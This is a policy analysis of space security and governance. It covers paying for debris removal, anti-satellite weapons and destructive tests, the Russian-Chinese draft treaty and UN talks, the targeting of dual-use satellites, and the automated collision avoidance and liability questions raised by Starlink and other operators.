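Long and Huang propose extending the space station's cross-waiver to debris removal. The waiver suits the owner and the remover, who both choose to take part and could each promise not to sue over damage to the stage or the removal craft. But Long and Huang also want states with satellites near the debris to join. Those states would give up possible claims and get only a general reduction in risk that everyone else would get too. It would be fairer to let them keep their claims, and to have the owner and remover agree in advance how to split any compensation, as Long and Huang suggest elsewhere.

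The station's ownership rules would need more changes. Each partner controls its own modules even when they are joined to others, but a removal craft and a captured stage move as one object and need a single operator. The stage's owner could keep title to it and hand over control only for the mission. The owner could also keep the right to halt the approach until capture, after which stopping could be more dangerous than continuing.

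Article 19 of the space station agreement, which covers technical data, is the best model of the three because it treats safety data differently from detailed designs. Under a similar clause, Russia could disclose a rocket stage's mass, grip points and leftover fuel without handing over engine drawings. National export controls would still apply.

### Paying for removal

Astroscale's contract for ADRAS-J2 is worth about ¥13.2 billion, or $82 million, according to Payload. At that price, removing all 50 objects would cost about $4.1 billion. Later missions should be cheaper because engineers will not have to develop the technology again, but a Zenit stage weighs three times as much as ADRAS-J2's target. Newman and Cheney expect governments to pay, because no company can earn enough from a cleaner orbit to cover the cost. They argue that a single country could start by removing its own debris.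 That would show that the technology works, but it would greatly reduce the risk only if the country were Russia or China.

Long and Huang want a treaty to create an international fund, overseen by COPUOS, with countries paying according to how much debris they have in orbit. Based on the 2025 ranking, Russia would pay about $2.8 billion of the $4.1 billion, or 68 per cent. The principle is fair, but Russia could block the fund because COPUOS decides by consensus. Countries could instead pay according to how many working satellites they have to protect, which would shift much of the bill to the United States. Such a fund should cover only objects launched before a fixed date, to avoid rewarding countries for leaving more debris in the future.

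China has some reason to cooperate without being paid. In November 2025 it had to launch an emergency spacecraft to its Tiangong station after debris damaged the window of a docked crew capsule. It could also do much of the debris removal itself, since its SJ-21 spacecraft has already captured and towed a satellite.

A fund could pay Russian and Chinese organisations to remove their own countries' debris. This would avoid the need for foreign consent and most of the export-control problem. But sanctions would make it hard to pay Russia's space industry, and Western governments would be financing skills that their own armed forces regard as a threat.

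## Norms against attacking satellites

A spacecraft that can tow away a dead rocket stage can also tow away a working satellite, and no treaty stops countries from building such a spacecraft. Governments have tried to protect satellites through capability limits, which restrict what a state may build or possess, and behaviour rules, which restrict what it may do with what it has. Russia and China have promoted a capability limit on weapons in space since 2008. The United States and its allies have concentrated on a behaviour rule against destructive tests since 2022.

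### Ways to attack a satellite

Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing anti-satellite weapons and sorts their weapons into five types. The United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals (Breaking Defense, 2026).

| Method | How it works | Debris | Identifying the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile from Earth (direct ascent) | Collides with the satellite | Usually a lot | Easy, because infrared sensors see the launch |
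| Co-orbital craft | Approaches in orbit, then grips, rams or shoots | From none to a lot | Fairly easy if trackers have followed the craft |
| Laser or other directed energy | Blinds a camera or damages parts | Usually none | Difficult, unless the satellite records where the beam came from |
| Jamming | Drowns out radio signals | None | Often possible, by locating the transmitter |
| Cyberattack | Disables or takes over computers, often on the ground | Usually none | Slow, and the accused can deny it |

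In active conflicts, countries have used only the non-destructive methods, according to the foundation. Jamming, for example, ends when someone switches off the transmitter, doesn't endanger the attacker's own satellites, and gives the victim less reason to retaliate.

A missile strike is different because it almost unavoidably creates debris. A satellite usually shatters completely when a collision delivers more than about 40 kilojoules per kilogram of the satellite's mass. A one-kilogram object moving at 10 kilometres per second carries 50 megajoules of energy, enough to shatter a 1,250-kilogram satellite. Designers therefore can't reduce the debris by making the weapon a little smaller.

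### Destructive tests since 2007

Four countries have destroyed their own satellites with missiles since 2007.

| Date | Country and target | Altitude | Catalogued fragments | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | China, Fengyun-1C | 865 km | About 3,500 | Most are still in orbit |
| February 2008 | United States, USA-193 | 250 km | About 175 | All fell within two years |
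| March 2019 | India, Microsat-R | 285 km | About 130 | All fell within about three years |
| November 2021 | Russia, Cosmos 1408 | 480 km | About 1,800 | Most have fallen |

Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 catalogued fragments from anti-satellite tests, including those during the Cold War, and 2,773 of the fragments are still in orbit. Most of those still in orbit come from the Chinese test, which took place at an altitude where atmospheric drag takes decades or longer to bring fragments down.

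The United States and India chose low targets, but even a low test can threaten higher spacecraft. If a fragment leaves the collision Δv faster than the satellite's original speed v, the far side of its orbit rises by about 4rΔv/v, where r is the original orbit's radius. At an altitude of 285 kilometres, an extra 100 metres per second would lift the far side by about 340 kilometres, to well above the space station. The fragment would still dip back to 285 kilometres on every orbit, where the air would slow it, which is why India's debris eventually came down.

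The American government said it shot down USA-193 to keep half a tonne of toxic fuel from reaching the ground. That may have been true, but the Navy used a missile-defence interceptor with modified software, so the operation also showed that a country with missile defences may already have an anti-satellite weapon. Russia's test forced the seven people on the space station, two of them Russian, to shelter in their docked spacecraft.

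### The Russian-Chinese draft treaty

In 2008, Russia and China presented their draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, and they revised it in 2014. The parties would promise not to place any weapon in space and not to use or threaten force against each other's space objects. These promises would go well beyond the Outer Space Treaty, which bans only weapons of mass destruction from orbit.

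The United States objected to the 2014 draft's definition of a weapon, which covers any space object produced or converted to damage or disrupt other objects. Whether an object counts as a weapon therefore depends on its owner's intentions. For example, a servicing craft with a robotic arm would be legal or illegal depending on why its owner built it.

American officials also objected that the draft had no verification system, though it suggested that the parties might add one later. And it would let countries build, stockpile and test ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, as long as they did not fire them at another party's satellites. China had already tested such a missile by 2008, and Russia tested one in 2021, so the draft would not have banned either country's most proven anti-satellite weapon.

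These objections are sound, but the United States also had its own plans to protect. In 2024 Russia argued that the Americans and their allies opposed a full ban because they intended to put weapons in space, according to Associated Press' *US acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026). On 14 September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons", but he did not explain what they were. Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) points out that they might use jamming or cyberattacks instead of physical force.

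China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, cited the announcement at the UN on 21 October. He argued that voluntary rules had failed to keep weapons out of space and that the draft treaty was the only legal text available, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported. The same day, Russia urged UN members to accept legal obligations not to place weapons of any kind in space, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

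Later that month a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired a projectile in orbit. *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources who said the projectile was aimed at a missile launched from Earth. If the sources are right, by the time Li gave the speech China had already launched the kind of weapon that its own draft would prohibit. The case also supports the American point about verification. Chinese state media had said Shiyan-33 was for experiments on the space environment, and a treaty without inspections would have given other countries no way to check this before the satellite fired.

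### The pledge against destructive tests

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. At least 37 countries have now made the same promise, including every member of the European Union.

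The pledge is much easier to verify than the draft treaty because nobody has to decide what a missile is for. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of the launch, radars in several countries track the target as it breaks up, and the fragments stay in view for months or years. Private companies can detect the fragments too, and after Russia's 2021 test, the tracking company LeoLabs independently confirmed that Cosmos 1408 had broken into many pieces.

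The pledge is simple because it covers so little. A country that makes it can still keep its missiles, build more and use them in a war. It can practise by firing at an empty point in space or at another missile that is falling back to Earth. It can also test weapons launched from orbit, so China's October test would have been allowed even if China had made the pledge.

Critics add that the pledge favours countries that have already tested. The United States destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008 and keeps what it learned, while a country that has never done so would have to rely on weapons it had not fully tested. This criticism is fair but easy to exaggerate, since non-destructive tests would teach a newcomer most of what it needed to know. India's abstention also suggests that governments that have tested do not always support the rule.

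A more serious weakness is that the pledge has mostly attracted countries that were not going to test anyway. Of those that have joined, only the United States has ever destroyed a satellite. It also operates most of the world's working satellites, so it had the most to lose from other countries' debris and gave up little by promising not to create any. The superpowers similarly accepted the ban on orbital nuclear weapons when they saw little military use for them.

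### The 2024 veto on nuclear weapons in orbit

Even that older ban is under strain. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon that it could station in orbit. Such a weapon would damage satellites without hitting them, because a nuclear explosion in space releases electrons that the Earth's magnetic field traps for months. Radiation from the American test of 1962 damaged or disabled at least six satellites, including Britain's first. A similar explosion today would affect thousands, including the attacker's own.

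The United States and Japan responded with a Security Council resolution that restated the ban and called on countries not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. On 24 April 2024, 13 of the council's 15 members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia called the text hypocritical and proposed a resolution against all weapons in space, which failed in May with seven votes for and seven against.

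Article IV still binds Russia despite the veto, and the resolution's call not to develop such weapons went beyond what the article requires. But if Russia had no such programme, it could have reassured other governments by letting the resolution pass, without giving anything up. In November 2026 German media, citing unnamed military and intelligence sources, reported that Russia might be about to deploy the weapon. The German government said it took the reports seriously but does not seem to have confirmed them (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*).

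If Russia did deploy one, other countries might struggle to prove it, as American officials feared about hidden bombs in the 1960s.

### Space-based missile defence

Golden Dome, a missile-defence system that President Trump announced in 2025, would put hundreds or thousands of armed interceptors in orbit. The Pentagon expects the whole programme to cost about $185 billion over its first ten years, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Space Force hopes to run an initial test in 2028.

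Space-based missile defence needs many interceptors because each can cover only a small part of the Earth at a time. If an interceptor has three minutes to reach a missile before its engines burn out, and averages 4 kilometres per second, it can reach targets up to 720 kilometres away, an area covering about 0.3 per cent of the Earth's surface. Satellites cannot hover, so a country would need roughly 300 interceptors in orbit to keep one within range of a given launch site, and about 3,000 to stop ten missiles launched together. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told Reuters that China would face the same problem as the Americans if it tried to cover the globe.

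Threatening satellites would take far fewer interceptors than stopping missiles. A satellite is the easier target because anyone can predict where it will be tomorrow, whereas a missile's path is known only once it is in flight. One of Reuters' sources called the Chinese weapon a "system of many targets". The interceptors would also be tempting targets, since a country planning a missile attack would want to open a gap in the defences first.

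The 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited space-based systems, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002, and no treaty now prohibits them. Russia and Belarus condemned Golden Dome in a joint statement at the UN in October 2026, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. The Chinese test makes it harder to present the race as purely American, although comments by the US Pacific commander, Admiral Sam Paparo, leave some doubt about what China was testing. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) reports that he described the missile launch from the ground as an attempt to hide the shot fired from orbit, so the missile may not have been the target.

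### Talks at the UN

Disagreement over whether to limit capabilities or set rules for behaviour has shaped UN talks since 2022. A working group that met in 2022 and 2023 concentrated on responsible behaviour. It also discussed how such norms might contribute to a binding treaty, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats*. The group ended without an agreed report after Russia objected. A smaller group of government experts did produce a report in August 2024, according to parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca (2024).

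By then the General Assembly had approved two rival successors, one on behaviour in space, which Western countries wanted, and one on a treaty, which Russia wanted. It merged them into a single group that is supposed to recommend ways of preventing an arms race in space "in all its aspects". The group meets in Geneva for two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

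The merger brought both sides into the same talks but did not settle their dispute. Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* describes how the first session, in April 2025, got stuck on the old disagreements about whether measures should be legally binding or voluntary, and whether they should address weapons or behaviour. Jessica West, a researcher at the same Canadian organisation, saw only cautious progress that July, with governments avoiding some of the main threats and limiting the role of outside groups.

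The July 2026 session was more concrete. The Philippine Space Agency reports that its delegation raised the need to protect satellites that serve civilians and humanitarian work, and to show restraint in activities that might interfere with others. Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) suggested that states give notice of close approaches where possible and promise not to approach other countries' satellites without consent. It also proposed announcing new technologies through Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, under which states already agree to inform the UN about their space activities as far as practicable.

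By early December the group had finished its second year with little progress, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026). West said the opposing governments seemed to be living in two different worlds. Half the group's scheduled sessions remain, but the American announcement and the Chinese test have made its original task of preventing an arms race look out of date.

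### How treaties protected monitoring satellites

The most successful rule against interfering with satellites came from missile treaties. In 1972, Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, which include reconnaissance satellites. They repeated the promise in later agreements, including Article X of New START.

The promise restricted behaviour rather than weapons, and both sides kept developing anti-satellite weapons while it was in force. The treaties never listed which satellites counted, so a government that wanted to be sure of complying had to leave nearly all of the other side's reconnaissance satellites alone.

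But the protection applied only to satellites that were verifying a treaty, which left out most communications and commercial satellites. It also applied only between the treaty's parties, so China was neither bound nor protected by it. And each promise lasted only as long as the treaty it belonged to. The last one lapsed with New START in February 2026.

Other law still gives the satellites some protection. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, and the Outer Space Treaty requires due regard for other countries' interests. Those rules plainly cover a missile strike, but it is much less clear whether they cover shining a laser at a satellite's camera for ten minutes. Doing so causes no lasting damage, but it would have broken New START if the camera was counting missile silos. The loss of New START's protection therefore matters most for temporary interference, which is the kind governments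 are most likely to try.

A 1971 agreement with no expiry date requires the United States and Russia to notify each other immediately if they detect interference with their missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. Notification might prevent a misunderstanding, but the agreement does not prohibit the interference.

A new missile treaty could restore the promise, but such treaties have become rare. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The two governments could instead promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring and warning satellites, even if they don't agree to limit any missiles. Both would still benefit because each needs to know what the other is deploying, perhaps more so now that the inspections have ended.

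### When a dual-use satellite is a lawful target

Most modern satellites serve both soldiers and civilians, which complicates any promise not to attack civilian satellites, as the war in Ukraine has shown. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's invasion, hackers broke into the ground network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They disabled tens of thousands of modems without affecting the satellite. Ukraine's armed forces used the service, and so did households across Europe. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia that May.

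Under the laws of war, an object is a lawful target only if it meets two conditions set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Even then, the attacker must take precautions to spare civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected advantage.

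KA-SAT probably met both conditions, because Ukraine's forces were using it and losing it at the start of an invasion would hurt them. It is harder to judge whether the civilian harm was excessive. The hackers disabled modems far outside Ukraine, but lawyers disagree about whether losing an internet connection counts as damage. The rules on targets apply to both sides of a war regardless of who was entitled to fight it, so even a lawful attack on KA-SAT would not make Russia's invasion lawful.

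Ukrainian troops have used Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, to communicate and to control drones. In October 2022, a Russian diplomat told the UN that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could be legitimate targets for retaliation. Military use can make a commercial satellite a legitimate target, but destroying one of Starlink's thousands of satellites would offer hardly any military advantage, because others would soon take over its traffic. Destroying enough of them to matter would scatter debris among the satellites of countries outside the war. Jamming the receivers near the front would be more useful and much easier to justify.

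The owner's nationality also matters. According to the Arms Control Association, CNN reported that Russia gave Iran satellite intelligence before a missile attack on an American base in Saudi Arabia on 27 March 2026. The head of the Space Force, General Douglas Schiess, later said that American weapons in orbit could defend troops against "space-enabled attacks", which may mean disabling the satellites that guide them. A Russian satellite that helped guide an attack might meet both conditions for a lawful target. But the United States was not at war with Russia, so it would also need a legal justification for using force against it.

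These cases explain why CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* asks whether armed forces will increasingly treat commercial satellites as legitimate targets. Li also called for study of the legal disputes that arise when space companies take part in other countries' wars. The companies have little control over whether their satellites count as legitimate targets, since that can change whenever an army starts using them.

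One proposal at the Geneva talks is to designate satellites that provide essential civilian services and protect them from attack. The Secure World Foundation suggested using the UN register of space objects, where states can already add details about a satellite's function. This would require no new treaty, but it would help least with the most important satellites. American GPS satellites, for example, guide both ambulances and bombs with the same signals. If the United States designated them as civilian, an enemy could reasonably reject the designation. If it did not, the world's most widely used navigation system would have no special protection.

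### Whether a norm has formed

The rule against destructive anti-satellite missile tests is not yet binding customary law. The countries that pledged to follow it did so voluntarily, without accepting a legal duty. Two of the four countries that have carried out such tests since 2007 voted against asking states to make that pledge.

There could still be a political norm against destructive anti-satellite tests that governments hesitate to break. No country is known to have carried out such a test since November 2021. But there were only four in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021, an average of one every 3.75 years. If tests came at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the following five years would be e^(−5/3.75), or about 26 per cent. The lack of tests since 2021 is encouraging, but could easily be luck.

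China's behaviour is also hard to interpret. Reuters' sources said that the October test created no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft. This could mean that China, which has its own crewed station to protect, now avoids creating debris even though it rejects the pledge. But the projectile may have missed, and if it hit a missile, much of the wreckage would have fallen straight back to Earth.

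Restraint about placing weapons in orbit is weakening. Meink said in December 2026 that the United States and its allies had long limited their space weapons in the hope that others would do the same, and that continuing to limit them had become "irresponsible". He confirmed that the United States had tested weapons in space. His account is too favorable to the United States, which destroyed satellites in tests before China did, but it shows that the government no longer considers restraint worthwhile.

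The rule against physically destroying another country's satellite has the best record, although it has no treaty of its own. No country is known to have broken it. When Russia invaded Ukraine, it had a missile that could destroy satellites, which it had tested three months earlier. Foreign satellites were soon helping Ukrainian forces find targets, but Russia used jamming and hacking rather than the missile. A norm may have played some part in that choice, but the risk of war with the United States and the futility of shooting at a network of thousands of satellites would also have discouraged an attack. Neither of these deterrents would protect an isolated, valuable satellite belonging to a weaker country.

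## Artificial intelligence in satellite operations

Rules on how states may behave in orbit assume that people control what satellites do. Software now makes many routine choices, including when to fire the thrusters. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites manoeuvre to avoid other objects more than 1,000 times a day without a person approving each manoeuvre. Most of this software is simpler than what people usually mean by AI, but it makes two gaps in space law more pressing. No rule settles which of two approaching satellites has to move, or what counts as fault when software makes the wrong choice.

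### Machine learning and ordinary automation

Ordinary automation follows rules that engineers wrote, such as firing the thrusters when a risk passes a set level. A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples, so its engineers cannot always explain a particular output.

| Task | Usual method | Role of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for conjunctions (predicted close approaches) | Physics models project orbits forward | Small, mainly in improving predictions |
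| Avoidance manoeuvres | Fixed thresholds | Little |
| Analysing images on board | Neural networks sort or discard pictures | Central |
| Approach and docking | Control software steers by camera, laser or radio | Sometimes helps recognise the target |
| Fault detection | Alarms when a temperature or voltage leaves its normal range | Growing, to spot unusual patterns |

Writers on the subject often call all of this AI. *The protection of AI-based space systems from a data-driven governance perspective* (Tricco, Almenar and colleagues) describes SpaceX's docking software as an AI autopilot, and *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) counts Starlink's collision avoidance as AI. But two Soviet spacecraft docked automatically in 1967, when machine learning was still mostly confined to laboratories.

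AI experiments in space predate the current boom. In 1999, NASA's Remote Agent planned a probe's activities and diagnosed simulated faults by reasoning from models that engineers had written. Starting in 2003, another NASA experiment let a satellite examine its own pictures and schedule new ones of events such as volcanic eruptions. In 2020, ESA flew a neural network that discarded cloudy images so that the satellite would not transmit useless data.

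Operators of satellites near Earth automate mainly because they have too many satellites and warnings to handle by hand. The Perseverance rover, by contrast, makes 88 per cent of its driving decisions itself, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. It has to because a radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, a delay that satellites near Earth do not have.

### One avoidance decision

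Deciding whether to move a satellite to avoid a collision starts with tracking. Radars measure where objects are, and some operators publish their satellites' predicted flight paths. The US military compares these paths every eight hours and warns operators of close approaches, called conjunctions. Each warning gives the expected miss distance and its uncertainty.

The operator's software then calculates the probability of a collision. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction across the line of approach, a good approximation is P = (R²/2σ²)·exp(−d²/2σ²). R is the distance between the objects' centres at which they would touch, d is the predicted miss distance, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in each direction. If R is 10 metres, σ is 100 metres and d is 300 metres, the probability is about 5.5×10⁻⁵, or one in 18,000.

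The software then compares this figure with a threshold. Most operators move a satellite if the risk exceeds one in 10,000, so they would not move this one. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC, its American regulator, that Starlink satellites move at a risk of three in 10 million, so in this case one would move.

An avoidance burn can be tiny if it comes early. Changing a satellite's speed by one centimetre per second shifts it about 2.6 kilometres along its path after a day, but less than 100 metres after half an orbit. However, early predictions are less certain, so operators who act early make more unnecessary burns. They must also check the new path for other possible collisions.

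Starlink's reported totals have quadrupled in 18 months.

| Six months ending | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The first two figures come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), and the third from *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The latest total works out at 36 manoeuvres a year for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation satellite.

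The increase overstates how much more dangerous orbit has become. De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* points out that SpaceX lowered its threshold in the same period that the count almost tripled. In the example above, lowering the threshold from one in 10,000 to three in 10 million would widen the miss distance that triggers a burn from about 280 to 440 metres. The number of objects passing within a given distance rises with the square of that distance, so the satellite would manoeuvre about 2.5 times as often in the same traffic.

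Nearly all of these burns turn out to be unnecessary. If each of the 207,152 manoeuvres had removed a risk of exactly three in 10 million, together they would have prevented 0.06 collisions. The true figure is probably higher, because many of the risks were well above the threshold, but most of the manoeuvres are still small precautions against unlikely collisions.

SpaceX also reported 22 cases in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. Twelve involved inconsistent radar tracking, in five cases of the same dead, awkwardly shaped object. Five involved newly launched satellites that nobody had screened properly, and three came from an outage of the military's warning website. In the other two, an operator had supplied an inaccurate flight path or none at all. SpaceX has an interest in blaming others' data, but if its account is right, smarter onboard software would have prevented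 few of the failures.

### Why one satellite needs right of way

Suppose two satellites are heading for the same point, and each can either climb or descend by the same amount. If the direction of each move is random, half the time both will move the same way and remain on course to collide. If one stays on its original path and only the other moves, they always avoid the collision.

Repeated attempts would help, since the chance that the two satellites' choices match five times in a row is only 3 per cent. But each satellite would have to detect the other's last burn before trying again, which can take hours with ordinary radar tracking.

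Real software would normally make the satellite due to pass above climb and the lower one descend, rather than choose at random. This works if both operators use the same prediction. When the tracking error is larger than the gap between the satellites, each operator may predict that its own satellite will pass above, in which case both will climb.

Airliners avoid this problem with equipment that exchanges signals, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Even that can fail if people overrule it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after both descended, one crew following its equipment and the other obeying an air traffic controller.

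Under SpaceX's usual agreement with other operators, a satellite passing through Starlink's altitudes moves first, well before the encounter, and Starlink handles any remaining risk nearer the time. Starlink can still act if the other operator does nothing. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved out of Starlink's way fewer than 20 times in six months. Having Starlink move instead suits SpaceX too, because its software works best when the other satellite does nothing unexpected.

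### Aeolus and Starlink in 2019

In late August 2019, ESA's analysts saw that its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus might hit a Starlink satellite. According to the chronology in the European External Action Service's *SOS SOS SOS*, ESA contacted SpaceX by Wednesday 28 August, and SpaceX did not plan to act. The collision risk passed ESA's threshold of one in 10,000 on Thursday evening. ESA decided on Sunday to move Aeolus, which fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, half an orbit before the encounter. ESA (2019) said this was the first time it had moved a satellite to avoid one in a large constellation.

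Staff at ESA and SpaceX seem to have lost touch rather than argued, although CTV News' *European Space Agency blinks in game of cosmic chicken* (2019), an Associated Press report, presented the incident as a refusal by SpaceX to give way. SpaceX said that the risk was only about one in 50,000 when it replied on 28 August, and that a fault in its paging system then kept its staff from seeing messages that the risk had risen. ESA's Holger Krag, whom Gizmodo Australia quotes, also said that SpaceX had acknowledged an early warning before the risk rose.

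ESA responded by proposing more automation, with machines generating "coordinated and conflict-free manoeuvre decisions", according to SpaceWar's *ESA spacecraft dodges large constellation* (2019). Automation would have removed the need for someone to read an email, but only if both operators' systems had selected the same satellite to move.

### China's complaint in 2021

China complained to the UN in December 2021 that its space station had twice dodged Starlink satellites, on 1 July and 21 October, with astronauts aboard. The first satellite had spent weeks descending from about 555 to 382 kilometres, according to The Space Review, and the station was flying at about 390. China said the second satellite kept manoeuvring and nobody outside SpaceX knew its plan, which made the risk hard to assess. It reminded the United States that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible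 for their companies, according to Pekingnology's *China Space Station conducted evasive manoeuvres to avoid collisions*.

The United States replied in January 2022 that it would have warned China directly if there had been a significant probability of collision, and that China had not tried to contact it (Breaking Defense, 2022). According to SpaceWatch.Global, neither government said how close the satellites came. SpaceNews reported that the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell confirmed both encounters from American tracking data and estimated that the October pass was within about three kilometres.

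Both governments may have been right, because a collision probability depends on how well the person calculating it knows the flight paths. SpaceX knew what its satellite would do next, so it could have calculated a risk close to zero. China had to allow for another burn at any moment. If the two had shared flight plans, China might not have needed to move its station.

The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which circulated the complaint, has no official role in settling such disputes. Jessica West told Breaking Defense that an exchange of diplomatic notes was better than a public quarrel but would not fill the gaps in traffic rules.

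### Direct contact between China and the United States

NASA and China first cooperated to avoid a collision between their satellites in October 2025, according to *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026). A NASA official said that the Chinese space agency had contacted NASA about a possible collision, recommended that NASA's satellite not maneuver and offered to move the Chinese one, which settled who had the right of way. Sayers also reports that neither side shared more than it had to.

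The contact has not become a general system of coordination. In December 2025 a Chinese rocket released satellites at altitudes that Starlink uses. SpaceX said that one came within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite and that nobody had coordinated with it beforehand. Three of the 22 failures that the company later reported came from this launch. SpaceX also says that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither flight paths nor contact details, although Sayers notes that some American, European and Japanese operators also withhold their flight paths.

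### Who runs traffic services

In 2018 President Trump directed the Department of Commerce to take over the American military's free collision warnings for civilian operators. The department's Office of Space Commerce is building the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) to provide them. By December 2026 TraCSS had 94 organisations with over 15,635 satellites as pilot users, according to the office's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026). SpaceX is one of them, so Starlink probably accounts for about 70 per cent of those satellites. Fourteen governments also have accounts, but China and Russia do not.

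TraCSS was still in pilot mode in August because of budget uncertainty (Jewett, 2026, *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*). In April, the Commerce Department had proposed halting work on it while developing a new structure that might charge users, according to ISS Tracker's *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS*. However, FedScoop reported that an official assured Congress the same budget would continue the programme. The request was for $11 million, compared with the $65 million the office received in 2024.

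The administration has argued that private companies can do the job. Industry groups replied that there was hardly a commercial market for tracking data, because Europe and China give it to their operators for free (The Space Review). The European Union's service, EU SST, covers more than 690 satellites and combines data from about 70 sensors, according to the European Commission's *EU SST celebrates 10 years of operations* (2026). Nineteen member states take part, and operators outside the EU can use its collision warnings for free. The European and American services have studied how to exchange information. This exchange matters because two operators who get different collision probabilities for the same encounter may disagree about whether either satellite needs to move.

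SpaceX now offers its own free tracking service. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes how nearly 30,000 star trackers, the cameras that Starlink satellites use to work out which way they are pointing, also spot passing objects. In late 2025 a Starlink satellite was due to pass about nine kilometres from another satellite. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, cutting the expected distance to about 60 metres. The system detected the change, and the Starlink satellite reacted within an hour.

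Stargaze cannot replace a public service. It covers only the lower part of low orbit, as a government expert told Breaking Defense (2026). Patton (2026), in *Space-Traffic Management and SSA Policy*, warns that Stargaze puts critical safety infrastructure in the hands of one company. Competitors would depend on SpaceX for warnings, including warnings about SpaceX's own satellites.

SpaceX has since agreed to supply Stargaze data to the US military in return for access to a military orbit catalogue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026). Democracy Now!'s *Las fuerzas armadas de EE.UU. otorgan a SpaceX acceso a los datos* (2026) calls the catalogue some of the Pentagon's most secret tracking data. The Space Force says its exchanges with companies involve only controlled but unclassified information. Either way, the deal will make it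 harder for Beijing to treat Starlink's traffic service as neutral.

### Supervision and fault when software acts

Victims of a collision in orbit have to prove fault under the Liability Convention, and the law firm Taylor Wessing argues that AI could leave them with no remedy. A neural network's reasoning may be impossible to reconstruct, so the victim cannot show negligence, and the operator can say that nobody could have foreseen what the system did. The firm adds that a state can hardly provide the continuing supervision required by Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty if it does not understand the system.

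The gap exists, but it is narrower than this suggests. The convention refers to the fault of a launching state or of people for whom it is responsible, so nobody has to prove that the software was at fault. A tribunal could ask whether people took enough care in designing, testing and using it. Giving an unpredictable system control of a satellite's thrusters might itself be negligent. Today's collision-avoidance software mostly applies thresholds that anyone with access to it can read.

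The harder problem is that no treaty sets a standard of care for avoiding collisions. Suppose a satellite stays put because its software calculates a collision risk of one in 20,000, and it then hits another satellite. Its owner could say that it followed the industry's usual threshold. The other satellite's owner could answer that Starlink would have moved its satellite at that risk. The question of which threshold is careful enough would be the same if a person had calculated the risk.

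Tricco and colleagues ask whether the software developer's country might be at fault, and whether AI should have legal personality, but leave both questions open. Under the convention, only a launching state pays, so the developer's country would owe nothing unless it was also a launching state. Legal personality would not help victims much, since a program has no money to pay them.

The most thorough treatment is a 267-page study that the International Institute of Space Law published in December 2024. It applies existing international law to AI in space, along with rules on data protection, procurement, export controls and telecommunications. It also draws comparisons with genetics, autonomous weapons, shipping and aviation, and ends with recommendations for international governance. In June 2025, the institute submitted a paper on the study to COPUOS, the UN space committee, where such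 papers inform delegates without committing them to anything.

Regulators can supervise satellites continuously without approving every burn. SpaceX's half-yearly reports to the FCC give its thresholds, manoeuvre counts and the cause of each failure, enough for a regulator to notice a pattern and ask questions. But SpaceX volunteered for this reporting and supplies the figures itself, and few other operators have to publish anything similar.

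### When a manoeuvre looks like an attack

After China's complaint, Chinese experts said SpaceX might have been testing how China would respond, according to Global Times' *Two close encounters of Starlink satellites possibly aimed to test China's sensibility* (2021). No evidence supports this. But when a satellite changes course without explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether it followed a software rule or an order, which invites such guesses.

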